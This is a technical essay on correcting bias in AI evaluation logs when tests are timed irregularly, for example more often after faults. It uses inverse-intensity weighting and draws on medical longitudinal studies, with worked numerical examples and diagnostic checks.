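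| When testing is heaviest | Weights without the baseline | Full weights |
|---|---|---|
| Same all year | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| First two quarters | −2.7 | −2.0 |
| Last two quarters | −1.3 | −2.0 |

The model is the same in all three rows. The shorter weights correctly remove the effect of extra tests on faulty deployments, but the slope still ranges from −1.3 to −2.7 because of the budget, so two companies with identical fleets could report declines that differ by a factor of two.

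Full weights count every stretch of time equally, which gives the slope a clear meaning even when the trend is not straight. Smith, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Semi-Parametric Sensitivity Analysis for Trials with Irregular and Informative Assessment Times*, express β as an average of the true curve over the study period, regardless of how many patients came in at each date. Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Trials with Irregular and Informative Assessment Times*, start their derivation without assuming that the trend model is right. They look for the curve of the chosen shape that is closest to the true one over the whole period. Their estimate of the intensity includes a smoothed baseline, which Buzkova and Lumley avoided having to estimate.

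Another solution is to fit a more flexible trend. If the analyst gives each quarter its own level, both sets of weights give 80%, 76%, 74% and 74%. Choosing the right shape for the trend takes some care when testing was uneven. Pullenayegum first used the unweighted data to choose a curve for the babies' drug levels, reasoning that weighting seldom changes the shape much. The best pair of terms was the logarithm and the cube of time. When she repeated the search with weights, the best pair was time and its cube, so she kept all three terms.

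Fitting the trend in an evaluation log both ways seems sensible. If the slopes agree, the baseline makes little difference and the simpler weights are enough. A large gap between the slopes suggests that a straight line describes the trend poorly, provided the log has enough tests in its quiet periods to estimate the baseline there.

### Stabilised weights

Weights that vary a great deal make an estimate less precise, because a few tests then dominate it. Stabilised weights reduce the variation by putting something in the numerator that offsets part of the denominator. Using λ₀(*t*) there is one example. Buzkova and Lumley go further and also use the variables in the trend model:

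stabilised weight = exp(δ′*X*(*t*)) / exp(γ′*Z*(*t*)).

The analyst gets δ by fitting a second intensity model with only the trend variables. If those variables account for all the differences in testing, the numerator and denominator are equal and every weight is 1. *On Flexible Inverse Probability of Treatment and Intensity Weighting* (2024) likewise notes that the stabilised method reduces to an ordinary unweighted analysis when there is no informative timing.

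Suppose a log covers two versions of a model. Testers run ten times as many tests on the new version as on the old one, and the timing of the tests is unrelated to faults. The trend model gives each version its own starting level but assumes that both decline at the same rate. Without stabilising, each test of the new version gets a weight of 1/10, so most of the tests in the log have little influence on the estimated slope. Stabilising sets every weight to 1, which reduces the variance of the slope estimate by about two thirds if the scores are equally noisy and the test dates equally spread out for both versions.

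The stabilised estimate depends on the assumption that both versions have the same slope. If the old version were declining faster than the new one, the estimate would mostly describe the new version, which has most of the tests. As with the baseline, a numerator that improves precision when the trend model is right also changes the estimate when the model is wrong.

### Correlated tests and standard errors

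Two tests of the same deployment tend to give more similar scores than tests of different deployments. Analysts usually fit such trends with generalized estimating equations, where they can supply a working correlation, a guess at how closely a deployment's scores are related. A good guess normally makes the trend estimate more precise.

With inverse intensity weights, the analyst should instead set the working correlation to independence, which treats the tests as unrelated. Pullenayegum explains that standard software treats a weight as information about how noisy a score is. If the working correlation links two tests, the software multiplies the gap between one score and the trend by the square roots of both tests' weights. A score from a faulty period, with a weight of 1/7, could then affect the fitted trend through a neighbouring test, with a multiplier based on √(1/7), or about 0.38.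 This is too large to cancel the intensity, so the bias returns. IrregLong's function for fitting the weighted trend allows only independence.

Working independence affects only how the analyst calculates the trend. The standard errors must still account for the similarity between tests of the same unit, because 1,000 tests of five deployments provide far less information about a fleet than 1,000 tests of 500 deployments.

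Standard errors should also account for the weights being estimated, which, surprisingly, usually makes them smaller. Suppose that by chance the faulty deployments get 80 tests one week instead of 70. An analyst who knew the long-run ratio and used weights of 1/7 would count those tests as 11.4 deployments and get an average of 77.7%. An analyst who estimated the ratio from that week's log would get 8, count the tests as 10 deployments, and get an average of 78%. The estimated weights correct for the chance excess of tests as well as for the testers' habits.

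Buzkova and Lumley give a formula for standard errors that accounts for the weights being estimated. Stefan and Pullenayegum (2026), in *Inverse‐Intensity‐Weighted Generalized Estimating Equations With Irregularly Measured Longitudinal Data and Informative Dropout*, warn that such formulas often produce confidence intervals that are too narrow in small samples. The "naive" standard errors, which treat the weights as known, are larger and sometimes do better.

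They generally advise using the bootstrap. For an evaluation log, this means drawing deployments at random with replacement, keeping all of each deployment's tests together, and repeating both steps of the analysis on the new sample. The spread of the results over many repetitions gives the standard error. Drawing individual tests instead would break up the histories that the intensity model needs.

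### The cost in precision

Weighting exchanges bias for noise. A common measure of the loss is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted tests that would give the same precision:

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

In the running example, the weights add up to 90 + 70/7 = 100, and their squares add up to 90 + 70/49 = 91.4. The effective sample size is 10,000/91.4, or about 109, which means the 160 weighted tests give about as much precision as 109 equally weighted ones. The standard error is 21% larger than that of the raw average. The formula assumes that all tests are equally noisy and independent, so it is only a rough guide for real logs.

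Weighting is worthwhile when the distortion is large. If a single run has a standard error of about 2 points, weighting raises the standard error of the average from about 0.16 to 0.19 points but removes a distortion of 6.75 points.

Weighting can increase the typical error when the log is short and the faults are mild. For example, suppose nine normal weeks and one faulty week produce 16 tests of only 20 tasks each, and faults lower the score by 3 points. The raw average is then about 1 point too low, with a standard error of 2.2 points. Weighting removes this bias but raises the standard error to 2.7 points. The typical error, counting both bias and noise, is about 2.5 points without weights and 2.7 with them.

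Large weights make the estimate less steady than small ones do. Suppose testers ran just one test in the ten faulty weeks of the original 100. That test would need a weight of 10 to represent all ten weeks. The log would have 91 tests but an effective sample size of only 53, and one score would make up a tenth of the final average. Analysts sometimes cap such weights, which introduces some bias but makes the estimate steadier.

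Buzkova and Lumley's analysis of a housing trial shows the exchange in real data. The trial followed 460 homeless veterans with psychiatric or substance abuse disorders for up to four years. One group got housing vouchers and a case manager, another got only a case manager, and a third got standard services. Researchers planned to ask participants every three months how many days they had been homeless, but participants often missed interviews or came at unscheduled times. The median number of follow-up interviews was nine in the voucher group and six in the standard group.

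Based on the intensity model, people who were worse off appeared to come in more often. Weighting lowered the estimated odds ratio for homelessness in the voucher group, compared with standard services, from 0.46 to 0.42. The estimated effect of a case manager alone changed from slightly harmful to slightly helpful, though neither estimate was distinguishable from zero. The standard error of this effect rose by more than a third, from 0.163 to 0.223 on the model's scale.

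The correction was modest, perhaps partly because visit rates varied little with homelessness. In the fitted model, someone who had been homeless for all of the previous three months came in at a rate only about 10% higher than someone with the same other characteristics who had not been homeless at all. The correction would be much larger for an AI team that responds to a fault with seven times as many tests.

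### Thinning the log instead of weighting it

Some analyses cannot easily use weights. Pullenayegum mentions generalized linear mixed models, which give each unit its own random departure from the trend, and latent class models, which sort units into hidden groups. For these she recommends multiple outputation, which discards tests at random with probabilities based on the weights. The technique was originally used for clustered data in which the observations within a cluster are interchangeable, and *Multiple outputation for the analysis of longitudinal data subject to irregular observation* (2016) adapts it to records with irregularly timed tests.

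In the running example, the analyst would keep every test from a normal week and each test from a faulty week with probability 1/7. On average, 10 of the 70 faulty-week tests remain. The thinned log has about 100 tests, an average of one per week, and the analyst can apply any standard method to it without weights.

A single thinning discards 60 usable results, and the estimate depends on which ones were kept. The analyst therefore repeats the thinning, analyses each thinned log separately and averages the estimates. For a simple average, many repetitions bring the precision close to that of the weighted analysis, which has the precision of about 109 tests. The standard error combines the uncertainty within each thinned log with the variation between the logs' estimates.

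Thinning may not need many repetitions. In the study of premature babies, Pullenayegum used 20 thinned datasets and found that running more would have gained almost nothing. Very large weights were a bigger problem. Babies whose last sample had shown a drug level in the highest of three bands went on to have samples at about 5% of the rate for babies not yet sampled, so their next results had weights about 20 times as large. Thinning keeps tests in proportion to their weights, so when a few weights are very large, it discards most of the other tests. Pullenayegum capped the top 5% of weights to prevent this, but the thinned datasets were still too small to support all three of her time terms, so she dropped the logarithmic one.

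## What must the log record for the weights to be right?

Inverse intensity weighting gives the right trend only if the log records enough about why each test happened. For the medical version, Yiu and Su require that assessment be at random given the record, that every kind of period have some chance of a test (positivity), and that the intensity model be correct. They also assume that the model's inputs are known at all times, including when nobody takes a measurement.

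### Assessment at random

Assessment at random (AAR) means that, given everything recorded before a moment, whether a test happens then is unrelated to the score it would give. Smith and colleagues define it as an equality between two distributions:

distribution of *Y*(*t*) given the past and a test at *t* = distribution of *Y*(*t*) given the past and no test at *t*.

For example, among deployments whose records look the same up to noon on Tuesday, under AAR the ones testers pick at noon would score the same on average as the ones they leave alone. If the ones they pick would score worse, assessment is not at random (ANAR).

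The name is confusing because under AAR, testers can react as strongly as they like to anything in the log. A team that tests seven times as often after a low score still satisfies AAR if it reacts to nothing else. In *Irregular Assessment Times in Randomized Controlled Trials*, Pullenayegum and Scharfstein distinguish AAR from two easier cases, where test times are unrelated to scores either outright or once the analyst accounts for fixed features already in the trend model. An unweighted fit is valid in both. Otherwise, AAR calls for weights, and ANAR calls for a sensitivity analysis, which recomputes the trend under a range of assumptions about what the log misses.

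Whether AAR holds depends on what the log records as well as on how testers behave. If testers react only to complaints, AAR holds as long as the log includes those complaints. Deleting them from the log would make the same tests ANAR.

### A complaint flag that misses some faults

In the fleet of 100 deployments, a complaint was open exactly when a deployment was faulty. Real complaints are less reliable, so suppose instead that a complaint is open 80% of the time when a deployment is faulty and 5% of the time when it is normal. On average, 8 of the 10 faulty deployments and 4.5 of the 90 normal ones would then have an open complaint at any moment.

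If testers look only at the flag, and test seven times a week when it is on and once a week when it is off, the raw log averages 73.4%. Weighting by the flag recovers the true average of 78%. The flag is sometimes wrong, but its errors don't bias the weighted average because flagged deployments get the same number of tests whether they are faulty or normal.

The result is worse if the testers notice the fault itself and test daily whether or not anyone has complained, while the log records only the flag. The raw log then averages 71.25%, as in the original example. The estimated intensity is 4.8 tests a week with the flag on and 1.1 with it off, which gives a weighted average of 75.2%. Weighting removes about 59% of the 6.75-point error.

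| | Deployments | Tests a week | True average | Logged average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag on | 12.5 | 60.5 | 67.2% | 61.5% |
| Flag off | 87.5 | 99.5 | 79.5% | 77.2% |

The weights give each row its proper share of the total, but they can't correct the mix of faulty and normal deployments within a row. Nearly three quarters of the remaining error comes from the second row. Only two of its deployments are faulty, but they account for 14 of its 99.5 tests, and the row has seven eighths of the weight in the average.

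In this example, missed faults affect the weighted average more than false alarms do. If nobody complained about a normal deployment, the average would rise from 75.2% to 75.9%. If users reported every fault but still raised the same false alarms, it would rise to 77.3%.

### Four reasons to run a test

The simplest trigger to correct for is the last logged score. A team might test an average of once a week after a good score and seven times a week after a bad one. If faults last two weeks on average and every test correctly identifies the model's state, the raw log averages 73.0%. *Summarizing the extent of visit irregularity in longitudinal data* (Lokku, Lim and colleagues, 2020) classifies such a rule as "visiting at random", the older name, if everyone follows it perfectly. When they do, weights based on the last score restore the true average of 78%.

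A test's weight depends on the score before it, not on the score it produces. The test that first reveals a fault gets a weight of 1, because the team was still testing weekly when it ran that test. The test that first shows a recovery gets a weight of 1/7. An analyst who gave every low score a weight of 1/7 would get an estimate of 78.6%, which is too high.

A recorded count of complaints works similarly. Lokku and colleagues say that visits arranged by a physician can be at random if the patient's chart contains everything the physician used to choose the date. An AI team's log therefore has to include the complaints the testers saw and when each one arrived. The intensity model must also match how the team responds. If testers ignore one or two complaints and start daily runs at the third, a model in which each complaint raises the testing rate by the same percentage will produce the wrong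 weights. Pullenayegum avoided a similar problem in her study of premature babies by sorting the last drug level into bands, each with its own sampling rate.

A software release is a convenient trigger because its date is known. If it reaches the whole fleet at once, the baseline intensity accounts for the extra testing. If it reaches deployments on different dates, the intensity model can include the time since each deployment received it.

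A close parallel arises in medical trials when a treatment leads clinicians to measure patients more often. Bobb, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Design of Pragmatic Trials Using Electronic Health Record Data*, simulated such a trial with 800 patients who had depression and opioid use disorder. Patients in usual care had 3.2 follow-up scores on average, and treated patients had 4.9 in the scenario the team considered realistic. Comparing each patient's best score gave severely biased results. Using one randomly chosen score per patient also gave biased results unless the analysis accounted for when the score was taken. Models that adjusted flexibly for time were unbiased.

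The same mistake is easy to make with evaluations. If the old version of a model has three runs and the new one has ten, and each run has a standard error of 1.8 points, the new version's best run will be about 1.2 points higher on average even if the two versions are equally good. Adjusting for time was tested in simulations where visit times depended on the treatment but not on how the patient was feeling, so the result covers tests prompted by a release but not extra tests prompted by faults the release caused.

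A tester's unrecorded hunch is the hardest trigger to handle. *Meeting the Assumptions of Inverse-Intensity Weighting for Longitudinal Data* (2020) notes that AAR is no longer plausible when patients book visits because their health has changed, for example during a flare, but clinics can restore it by collecting extra information. Yiu and Su raised this concern about a Toronto clinic for psoriatic arthritis, a disease of the joints and skin. Patients had appointments every 6 to 12 months but could also come in during a flare, and the records left out factors such as whether they could afford treatment.

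A tester's hunch breaks AAR only if it reflects something about the model that isn't already in the log. AAR still holds if a tester runs an evaluation because they have a free afternoon, or if their suspicion comes entirely from last week's logged score. In the second version of the flag example, testers test daily whenever the model is faulty, as if their hunches were always right.

### How quickly a score goes out of date

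Past scores can sometimes make up for a missing record of the hunches that prompted tests. If a fault lasts for months, the first test to find it leaves a score in the log, and that score can then account for most of the later tests. Smith and colleagues warn that relying on past scores fails when the time between assessments is long compared with how fast the outcome can change. For some outcomes, even several days may be too long.

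In the running example, suppose testers notice every fault immediately and test seven times as often while it lasts, and the analyst estimates the intensity from the last score alone. The raw scores average 71.25% however long the faults last, but the weighted average varies a great deal with their length.

| Average length of a fault | Estimated test rate after a bad score, relative to a good one | Weighted average | Error removed |
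|---|---|---|---|
| 10 weeks | 6.4 times | 77.7% | 95% |
| 2 weeks | 4.9 times | 76.6% | 79% |
| 1 day | 1.7 times | 72.1% | 13% |

AAR fails in all three rows because the first test of each fault comes sooner than we would predict from the record. This hardly matters when faults last ten weeks, but when they last one day, the last score is usually out of date and so explains little about when tests happen.

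An analyst who sees the ratio of 1.7 in the second column could easily conclude that the testers barely react to problems, when they are in fact testing seven times as often. The uncorrected error is largest where the testers appear to react least.

### Retests prompted by chance

Many retests follow a low score that was only bad luck. These don't bias a pooled average, which counts every test equally.

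For example, a team might test a model that never changes and has a true pass rate of 80%. The team runs a 500-task evaluation each week, with a standard error of about 1.8 points, and repeats it once whenever the weekly result is below 80%. About half of the weekly runs lead to a retest. The retests still average 80%, because bad luck in the first run does not carry over to the second. In a long log, the average of all runs is therefore also 80%.

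The distortion in the running example comes from faults that persist. During a two-week fault, a low score means the next score will probably be low too, so a team that tests more after low scores collects more of them. Showing that the raw average is wrong therefore requires evidence that the scores are related to one another, as well as evidence that low scores lead to more tests.

Teams can still bias the average by how they use chance retests. If they throw away the low score and keep the retest, the average rises to 80.7%, because they have replaced unlucky runs but kept the lucky ones. Averaging the two runs, so that each week counts once, gives 80.4%. Weekly averaging would have corrected the bias in the running example, but here it introduces an error that the pooled average doesn't have.

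This reasoning applies to noise that changes with each run, such as the random choice of answers. If a broken grader lowers the scores on both the original run and the retest, the error persists, and the log will contain too many of the affected scores.

### Facts the log must hold between tests

Pullenayegum and Scharfstein require that, at every time *t*, the value of each input to the intensity model be known before *t*. The inputs to the intensity at *t* therefore cannot include the score at *t*, or a complaint that an engineer enters only after a test has confirmed the problem.

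The testers who look only at the complaint flag illustrate why the values between tests matter. Each week they run 87.5 tests on deployments with the flag on and 87.5 on the rest. If the log records the flag only at each test, these counts fit two different situations. Either 12.5 deployments were flagged and tested seven times as often as the others, or half the fleet was flagged and every deployment got 1.75 tests a week. The true average is 78% in the first case and 73.4% in the second. Repeated tests of the same deployment would give the analyst some clues, but only a record of the flag between tests can directly show what share of deployments were flagged.

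The last logged score does not have this problem because it stays the same until the next test. It is a valid input on any day, although it may be a poor guide to the model's current state.

The log must also include untested deployments. Zhang and colleagues examined 4,041 patients in the first stage of STAR*D, a large trial of depression treatments, and 481 of them had no follow-up assessments. Excluding these patients changed the estimated burden of symptoms over 16 weeks, which adds up the average symptom score over time, from 162 to 157. It also reversed some findings about who was assessed more often. Retired patients had fewer assessments than employed ones when everyone was included, but appeared to have more when the 481 were excluded.

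Analysts can put such patients back if the original data include them. But if a company creates a record for a deployment only when someone first tests it, reconstructing the full fleet later may be impossible.

### Periods that nobody tests

Positivity requires the test intensity to be above zero in every kind of period that the trend is meant to cover. If testers run evaluations only while the model is faulty, every score in the running example comes from the faulty state and the log averages 60%. No set of weights can recover the true average of 78%, because a weighted average of scores near 60% is still near 60%. If faulty time doubled from 10% to 20%, the true average would fall by two points, but the log's average would stay at 60% and show no trend.

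Testing only when the complaint flag is on causes the same problem, but less obviously. False alarms put some normal periods into the log, which then averages 67.2%. Since the flag is on for every test, all tests get the same weight, and the weighted average is also 67.2%. An analyst who saw scores from both states might wrongly conclude that the log covered everything.

A small amount of testing satisfies positivity but may be too little to be useful. If testers ran one test every ten weeks on each deployment without a complaint, and still tested the others daily, the fleet would get about 96 tests a week. The weights would restore the average to 78%, but each test without a complaint would count 70 times as much as one with a complaint. The usual formula gives an effective sample size of about 11 for those 96 tests.

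Strictly speaking, a fixed weekly schedule also breaks positivity, because a team that always tests on Mondays has no chance of testing on a Tuesday. This does no harm if the model behaves the same on both days. Coulombe, Moodie and colleagues (2021), in *Estimation of the Marginal Effect of Antidepressants on Body Mass Index*, suggest dividing time more coarsely when positivity is unrealistic, for example by asking whether a measurement happened in a given week instead of on a given day. Using weeks would not help with a fault that appears only at weekends.

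### When one test changes the reasons for the next

Tests can affect the variables that prompt later tests. Every test resets the time since the last one. A bad result may also put a deployment on a watch list, which prompts more tests and may lead engineers to change the deployment. Coulombe and colleagues call such a variable endogenous and warn that weights based only on its latest value can leave a bias.

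A log covers only the moments when a test happened. Suppose two versions of a model are equally reliable, each faulty 10% of the time. Testers run the new version every day because it is new, but run the old one daily only when it is faulty and weekly otherwise. The new version's log averages 78% and the old version's averages 71.25%, so the new version looks 6.75 points better.

The occurrence of a test is a collider here, meaning that two causes, the version and the model's condition, both affect it. Looking only at cases where a test occurred can create a false association between those causes. Ordinary weights remove this association if the log records both the version and the information testers had about the faults.

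The harder case arises when earlier tests have changed the variables themselves. The choice of version can then be connected to today's score through a chain of past tests, and the latest value of each variable may not capture the whole chain. Coulombe and colleagues therefore weight by the entire history of tests and gaps. If *p* is the estimated probability of a test on a given day, their cumulated weight is

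1 / (product of *p* over days with a test × product of (1 − *p*) over days without one).

Suppose a deployment has a 10% chance of being tested on each of two quiet days and a 60% chance on the third day, and is tested only on the third. Multiplying the probabilities of what happened each day gives 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.486, so the weight is 1/0.486, or about 2.1. An ordinary weight would use only the third day's probability and give 1/0.6, or about 1.7.

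These products soon become tiny. A hundred quiet days without a test would multiply the weight by more than 37,000. Coulombe and colleagues therefore stabilise the weight by dividing each day's probability by the corresponding probability from a simpler model that leaves out the changing variables.

They tested the method on simulated datasets of 500 patients each, with a true treatment effect of 1. Across eight settings, estimates using the ordinary weights were off by between 0.03 and 0.34 on average, and those using the better of two stabilised versions were off by at most 0.05. They then compared weight gain in 246,503 people who had started one of two antidepressants, citalopram or fluoxetine. The estimated difference in body mass index was −0.40 with ordinary weights, −0.61 with the better stabilised weights and −0.65 when the analysis ignored visit times. Negative figures mean less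 gain on citalopram. Nobody knows the true difference, so the real data can't show which weights are better.

The warning is most relevant when tests change later scores. In the simulations, the outcome depended on the time since the last visit and on a covariate that changed only at visits, so a different pattern of visits would have led to different outcomes. Even when tests change the model, ordinary weights give the average score that the fleet actually had, provided that AAR holds and the intensity model is correct. But they can't separate the effect of a release from the effects of the extra testing it prompted. An analyst who wants to know the release's own effect has a reason to use cumulated weights and see whether the answer changes.

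### Checks an analyst can run

Lokku and colleagues propose first dividing the period into bins and finding the share of units with no test, one test or more than one test in each bin. On a perfectly regular schedule, every unit has one test per bin. Missed tests raise the share with none, and extra tests raise the share with more than one.

Among 6,470 healthy children for whom check-ups were recommended at set ages, more than 67% had no visit in the average bin and fewer than 3% had more than one, which looks like a schedule with many missed appointments. Among 473 patients with childhood lupus, 22% had no visit in the average six-month bin, 39% had one and 39% had more than one. No choice of bin width made the lupus patients' visits look like a regular schedule.

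Pullenayegum's software condenses such counts into an index that is 0 for a perfect schedule and 0.25 for visits at completely random moments. The index was 0.18 for the babies' blood samples. A high index is not evidence of bias, because testing at random moments also produces one, even though the timing is unrelated to the model's condition.

The next check is to regress test times on past scores, using the same kind of intensity model that supplies the weights. In the lupus data, each extra point of disease activity at the previous visit raised the visit rate by 2%, so a patient 20 points worse would come in nearly 50% more often. A clear relationship like this rules out the easiest case, in which timing is unrelated to past results. Finding no relationship is weaker evidence because, as Pullenayegum and Scharfstein write, "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence". The one-day faults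 above show how a strong reaction can look weak.

An analyst can also look for differences between units that the recorded variables don't explain, for example by adding a frailty to the intensity model. A frailty is a hidden multiplier that makes some units' test rates permanently higher than others'. In a later stage of STAR*D, Pullenayegum and Scharfstein found almost no variation of this kind, with a standard deviation below 0.01.

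A related diagnostic also uses the scores. The analyst fits a model that gives each deployment its own typical score and its own slope over time, then checks whether deployments with low predicted scores had more tests or shorter gaps between them. If the log mixes scheduled and triggered tests, a Cox regression of test times on the same predictions is a natural choice.

This test works best when some deployments are persistently worse than others. If every deployment is faulty for 10% of the year, they will all have similar typical scores and similar numbers of tests. Comparing their totals would therefore reveal no problem, even though the raw average from the log would still be 6.75 points too low.

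None of these checks can prove AAR, because the log has no scores from the moments when nobody ran a test. In the flag example, if testers looked only at the flag, and 93% of the flagged deployments and 14% of the others were faulty, the log could have the same counts and averages as when testers reacted to the fault itself. But AAR would hold, and the true average would be 75.2% instead of 78%. A longer history of each deployment might separate the two explanations, but the analyst would still have to ask whether testers reacted to something missing from that history.

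Knowledge from outside the log can therefore matter more than any of the tests. Smith and colleagues studied a trial of 301 people with uncontrolled asthma who were due for assessments every three months but often had them much later. The gaps between assessments hardly differed by treatment group or previous symptom score, so a regression on past scores would have found little. But the investigators believed that some participants had paid less attention to requests while they felt well, and that others had delayed replying because they were ill or in hospital. Symptoms also changed considerably between assessments. Smith and colleagues therefore used a sensitivity analysis to see how the trial's results would change without assuming AAR.

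## Can the weights be estimated from the log of a single model?

In the fleet of 100 deployments, the analyst could estimate how strongly testers reacted to complaints because at any moment some deployments had a complaint and others did not. Many evaluation logs follow only one model. An analyst can still estimate weights from such a log, but only with an extra assumption about how the testers behave, and the weights are rough unless the model has gone wrong and recovered many times.

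### Why the usual estimate fails

Cox regression picks the γ that maximises the partial likelihood, a product with one factor for each test. Given that a test happened at some moment, the factor is the probability that it fell on the unit it did:

exp(γ′*Z* of the tested unit) / sum of exp(γ′*Z*) over all units in service.

With one unit in service, this factor is exp(γ′*Z*)/exp(γ′*Z*) = 1 for every γ. The whole product is then 1 however long the log is, so no value of γ fits better than any other.

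The difficulty comes from the baseline testing rate, which the method allows to vary over time in any way. A week of daily tests after a low score could mean that the testers react to low scores, or that they were testing everything daily that week. With a fleet of deployments, the analyst could tell which by checking how often testers ran the others that week.

### A log with nine gaps

Suppose testers run one model ten times in 40 days. It scores 80% when normal and 60% when faulty, and for simplicity the scores have no noise.

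| Day | 0 | 7 | 14 | 20 | 21 | 22 | 24 | 25 | 33 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score (%) | 80 | 80 | 80 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 80 | 80 | 80 |

After good scores, the gaps to the next test are 7, 7, 6, 8 and 7 days. After bad scores they are 1, 1, 2 and 1. If the test intensity depends only on the last score and stays constant until the next test, the best estimate of each rate is the number of gaps divided by their total length. That gives 5/35 = 0.143 tests a day after a good score and 4/5 = 0.8 after a bad one. The ratio is 5.6, so a test that follows a bad score gets a relative weight of 1/5.6, or 0.18.

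The test on day 0 has no gap before it, so leave it out for now. The other nine average 71.1%. With the weights, the average is

80 − 20 × (1 + 3 × 0.18) / (5 + 4 × 0.18) = 74.6%.

The "1" in the numerator is the test on day 20, which found the fault. It followed a good score, so it keeps its full weight and makes up nearly two thirds of all the weight on bad scores. Gasparini, Abrams and colleagues (2019), in *Mixed‐effects models for health care longitudinal data with an informative visiting process*, give each patient's first observation a weight of 1. Doing the same for the test on day 0 would raise the average to 75.4%, so this fairly arbitrary choice noticeably changes the result.

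The ratio is very uncertain because it is estimated from only nine gaps. The standard error of its logarithm is √(1/5 + 1/4) = 0.67, so the 95% interval runs from about 1.5 to 21. This interval relies on a normal approximation, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against that when an evaluation has fewer than a few hundred data points. The approximation makes little difference here, since the exact interval, assuming constant rates, is 1.3 to 21.6.

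The average varies much less than the ratio. It is 72.2% if the true ratio is 1.5 and 75.6% if the true ratio is 21. An infinite ratio, which would give no weight to any test after a bad score, would raise the average only to 76%.

### Measuring time since the last test

One way to avoid assuming constant rates is to restart the clock at every test. If *u* is the time since the last test, the intensity becomes

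λ(*t* | past) = *h*₀(*u*) exp(γ′*Z*(*t*)).

The baseline *h*₀ can still have any shape, but it now depends on *u* instead of the date. The analyst can then treat the nine gaps as nine units that all entered service at *u* = 0, and compare which ended sooner. Statisticians call this model a modulated renewal process.

Lin and Fine (2009) proved in *Pseudomartingale estimating equations for modulated renewal process models* that estimates based on the gaps between events can converge to the right answer from a single sequence, provided the sequence is stable enough for its long-run averages to settle. They applied the method to earthquakes in Taiwan. The choice of time scale matters for fleets too, because if the baseline depends on the time since the last event, the ordinary Cox equation on the calendar scale gives the wrong γ however many units there are (Dabrowska and Ho, *Estimation in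 a semiparametric modulated renewal process*).

In the nine-gap log, however, this more flexible model gives an infinite estimate of γ. Every gap after a bad score is shorter than every gap after a good one, so the partial likelihood keeps rising as γ grows. The figure of 5.6 can be obtained only by assuming constant rates. The estimate would be finite if the two groups of gaps overlapped in length.

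The baseline also no longer cancels out of the weights. On the calendar scale, the analyst could drop λ₀(*t*) because it was the same for every unit at a given moment. But the time since the last test depends on what earlier tests found, so *h*₀(*u*) has to stay in the weight.

Leaving out *h*₀(*u*) can cause a large error. Suppose that in the original running example the chance of a test rises in proportion to *u*, the time since the last test, and that gaps average seven days in normal periods and one day in faulty ones. For the average gap to be one-seventh as long, the intensity at any given *u* has to be 49 times as high in faulty periods. Using exp(−γ′*Z*) alone would therefore give tests in those periods a weight of 1/49 and produce an average of 79.7% instead of 78%. The full weight, 1/{*h*₀(*u*) exp(γ′*Z*)}, gives 78% on average.

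Gasparini and colleagues measured time since the last visit and used the short weights. The baseline was nearly flat in most of their simulations, so the difference should be small there. But if a team tests on a fixed schedule, its baseline will be far from flat.

Comparing gaps also requires the testing rule to stay the same throughout the log. Suppose a team tests weekly for 50 weeks, then daily for the next 50 because runs have become cheaper, and never reacts to scores. The model is faulty 5% of the time in the first half and 20% in the second. Most of the bad scores come from the second half, when all gaps were short, so an analyst would conclude that the team tests about 1.5 times as often after a bad score. The true average falls from 79% to 76% between the two halves. The raw averages match this, but the weighted averages fall only from 79.3% to 77.2%.

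Lindqvist (2006), in *On the Statistical Modeling and Analysis of Repairable Systems*, describes a common precaution in the analysis of equipment failures. Analysts first check whether the gaps between failures get longer or shorter over time, and treat the gaps as interchangeable only if they find no trend. A short log may have too few gaps for this check to detect a trend.

### Assuming a formula for the intensity

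If the analyst is willing to write the whole intensity as a formula with a few unknown numbers, one unit is enough. Lindqvist gives the likelihood for a single system followed from time 0 to τ. With one type of event, it is

*L* = {product of λ(*t*) over all event times} × exp{−∫₀^τ λ(*u*) d*u*}.

The first part rewards a high intensity when tests happened, and the second penalises it for all the time that passed, including the time without tests. With one constant rate *a* after good scores and another, *b*, after bad ones, the logarithm for the nine-gap log is

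5 log *a* − 35*a* + 4 log *b* − 5*b*,

which is largest at *a* = 5/35 and *b* = 4/5, the rates found above. The formula also deals with an unfinished last gap. If the log closed on day 50 with no test since day 40, the time after good scores would be 45 days, *a* would fall to 0.111 and the ratio would rise to 7.2.

The analyst can add a term for calendar time, to capture changes such as a steady rise in the testing budget, or a term for the time since the last test. If the log is varied enough, the analyst can then separate the testers' reaction to scores from these other effects.

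A log with only one fault isn't enough to tell whether the scores or something else led to the more frequent testing. Suppose a release on day 20 led the team to test almost daily until day 25, whatever the scores. The dates and scores in the table would fit this explanation equally well. But the test on day 20 would then belong to the busy stretch, so its weight would be 0.18 instead of 1, and the full weights would give an average of 77.1% instead of 74.6%. We could tell the two explanations apart only with outside knowledge or a second fault with no release near it.

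A constant rate also describes this team poorly. After good scores, they always waited six to eight days, as if following a timetable. A constant daily chance of testing would have produced some gaps of one day and others of two or three weeks.

The error from this is often small. In the running example, suppose faults last two weeks on average and the team always waits exactly seven days after a good score and one day after a bad one. Weights based on the average gaps then give an average of 77.7% instead of 78%, because the test that finds a fault counts for a full week even though the model was normal for part of it.

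### Using a written testing policy

Some teams may have a testing policy that sets the rates, so they don't need to estimate them. If the policy calls for weekly tests, and daily tests after a bad score, the weight after a bad score is 1/7. In the nine-gap log, this weight gives an average of 74.9%, close to the 74.6% from the estimated weights. The averages differ because the testers skipped day 23.

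This assumes that people follow the policy. Stefan and Pullenayegum worked with data from STAR\*D, a depression trial whose protocol recommended visits at weeks 2, 4, 6, 9 and 12. Many patients came earlier or later, so the researchers could not take the visit rates from the protocol. Instead, they used the protocol to build better predictors of visits. For each day, they recorded whether a patient was not yet due, within three days of the recommended date or more than three days late, and whether the patient had made fewer or more visits than the protocol recommended. They used these predictors to estimate the chance of a visit that day.

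An AI team could do the same with days overdue and runs missed. This gives the intensity model a realistic timetable, and the team still uses the log to estimate how closely people kept to it. But there is still no chance of testing on days that the timetable rules out unless the policy chooses some test dates at random, with known probabilities.

### Pooling units that share a trigger rule

Another solution is to find more units. A company may run the same model at several endpoints, or have logs from earlier versions. Lindqvist notes that analysts usually multiply the likelihoods of several systems, which assumes that the systems are independent and work in the same way.

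Estimating the weights from several endpoints requires that testers respond in the same way to each, because γ describes the testers. The endpoints' scores may differ, which helps because *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) reports large differences in stability between providers serving the same nominal model, and even within one provider. An analyst could estimate one γ from all the endpoints and still fit a separate trend to each.

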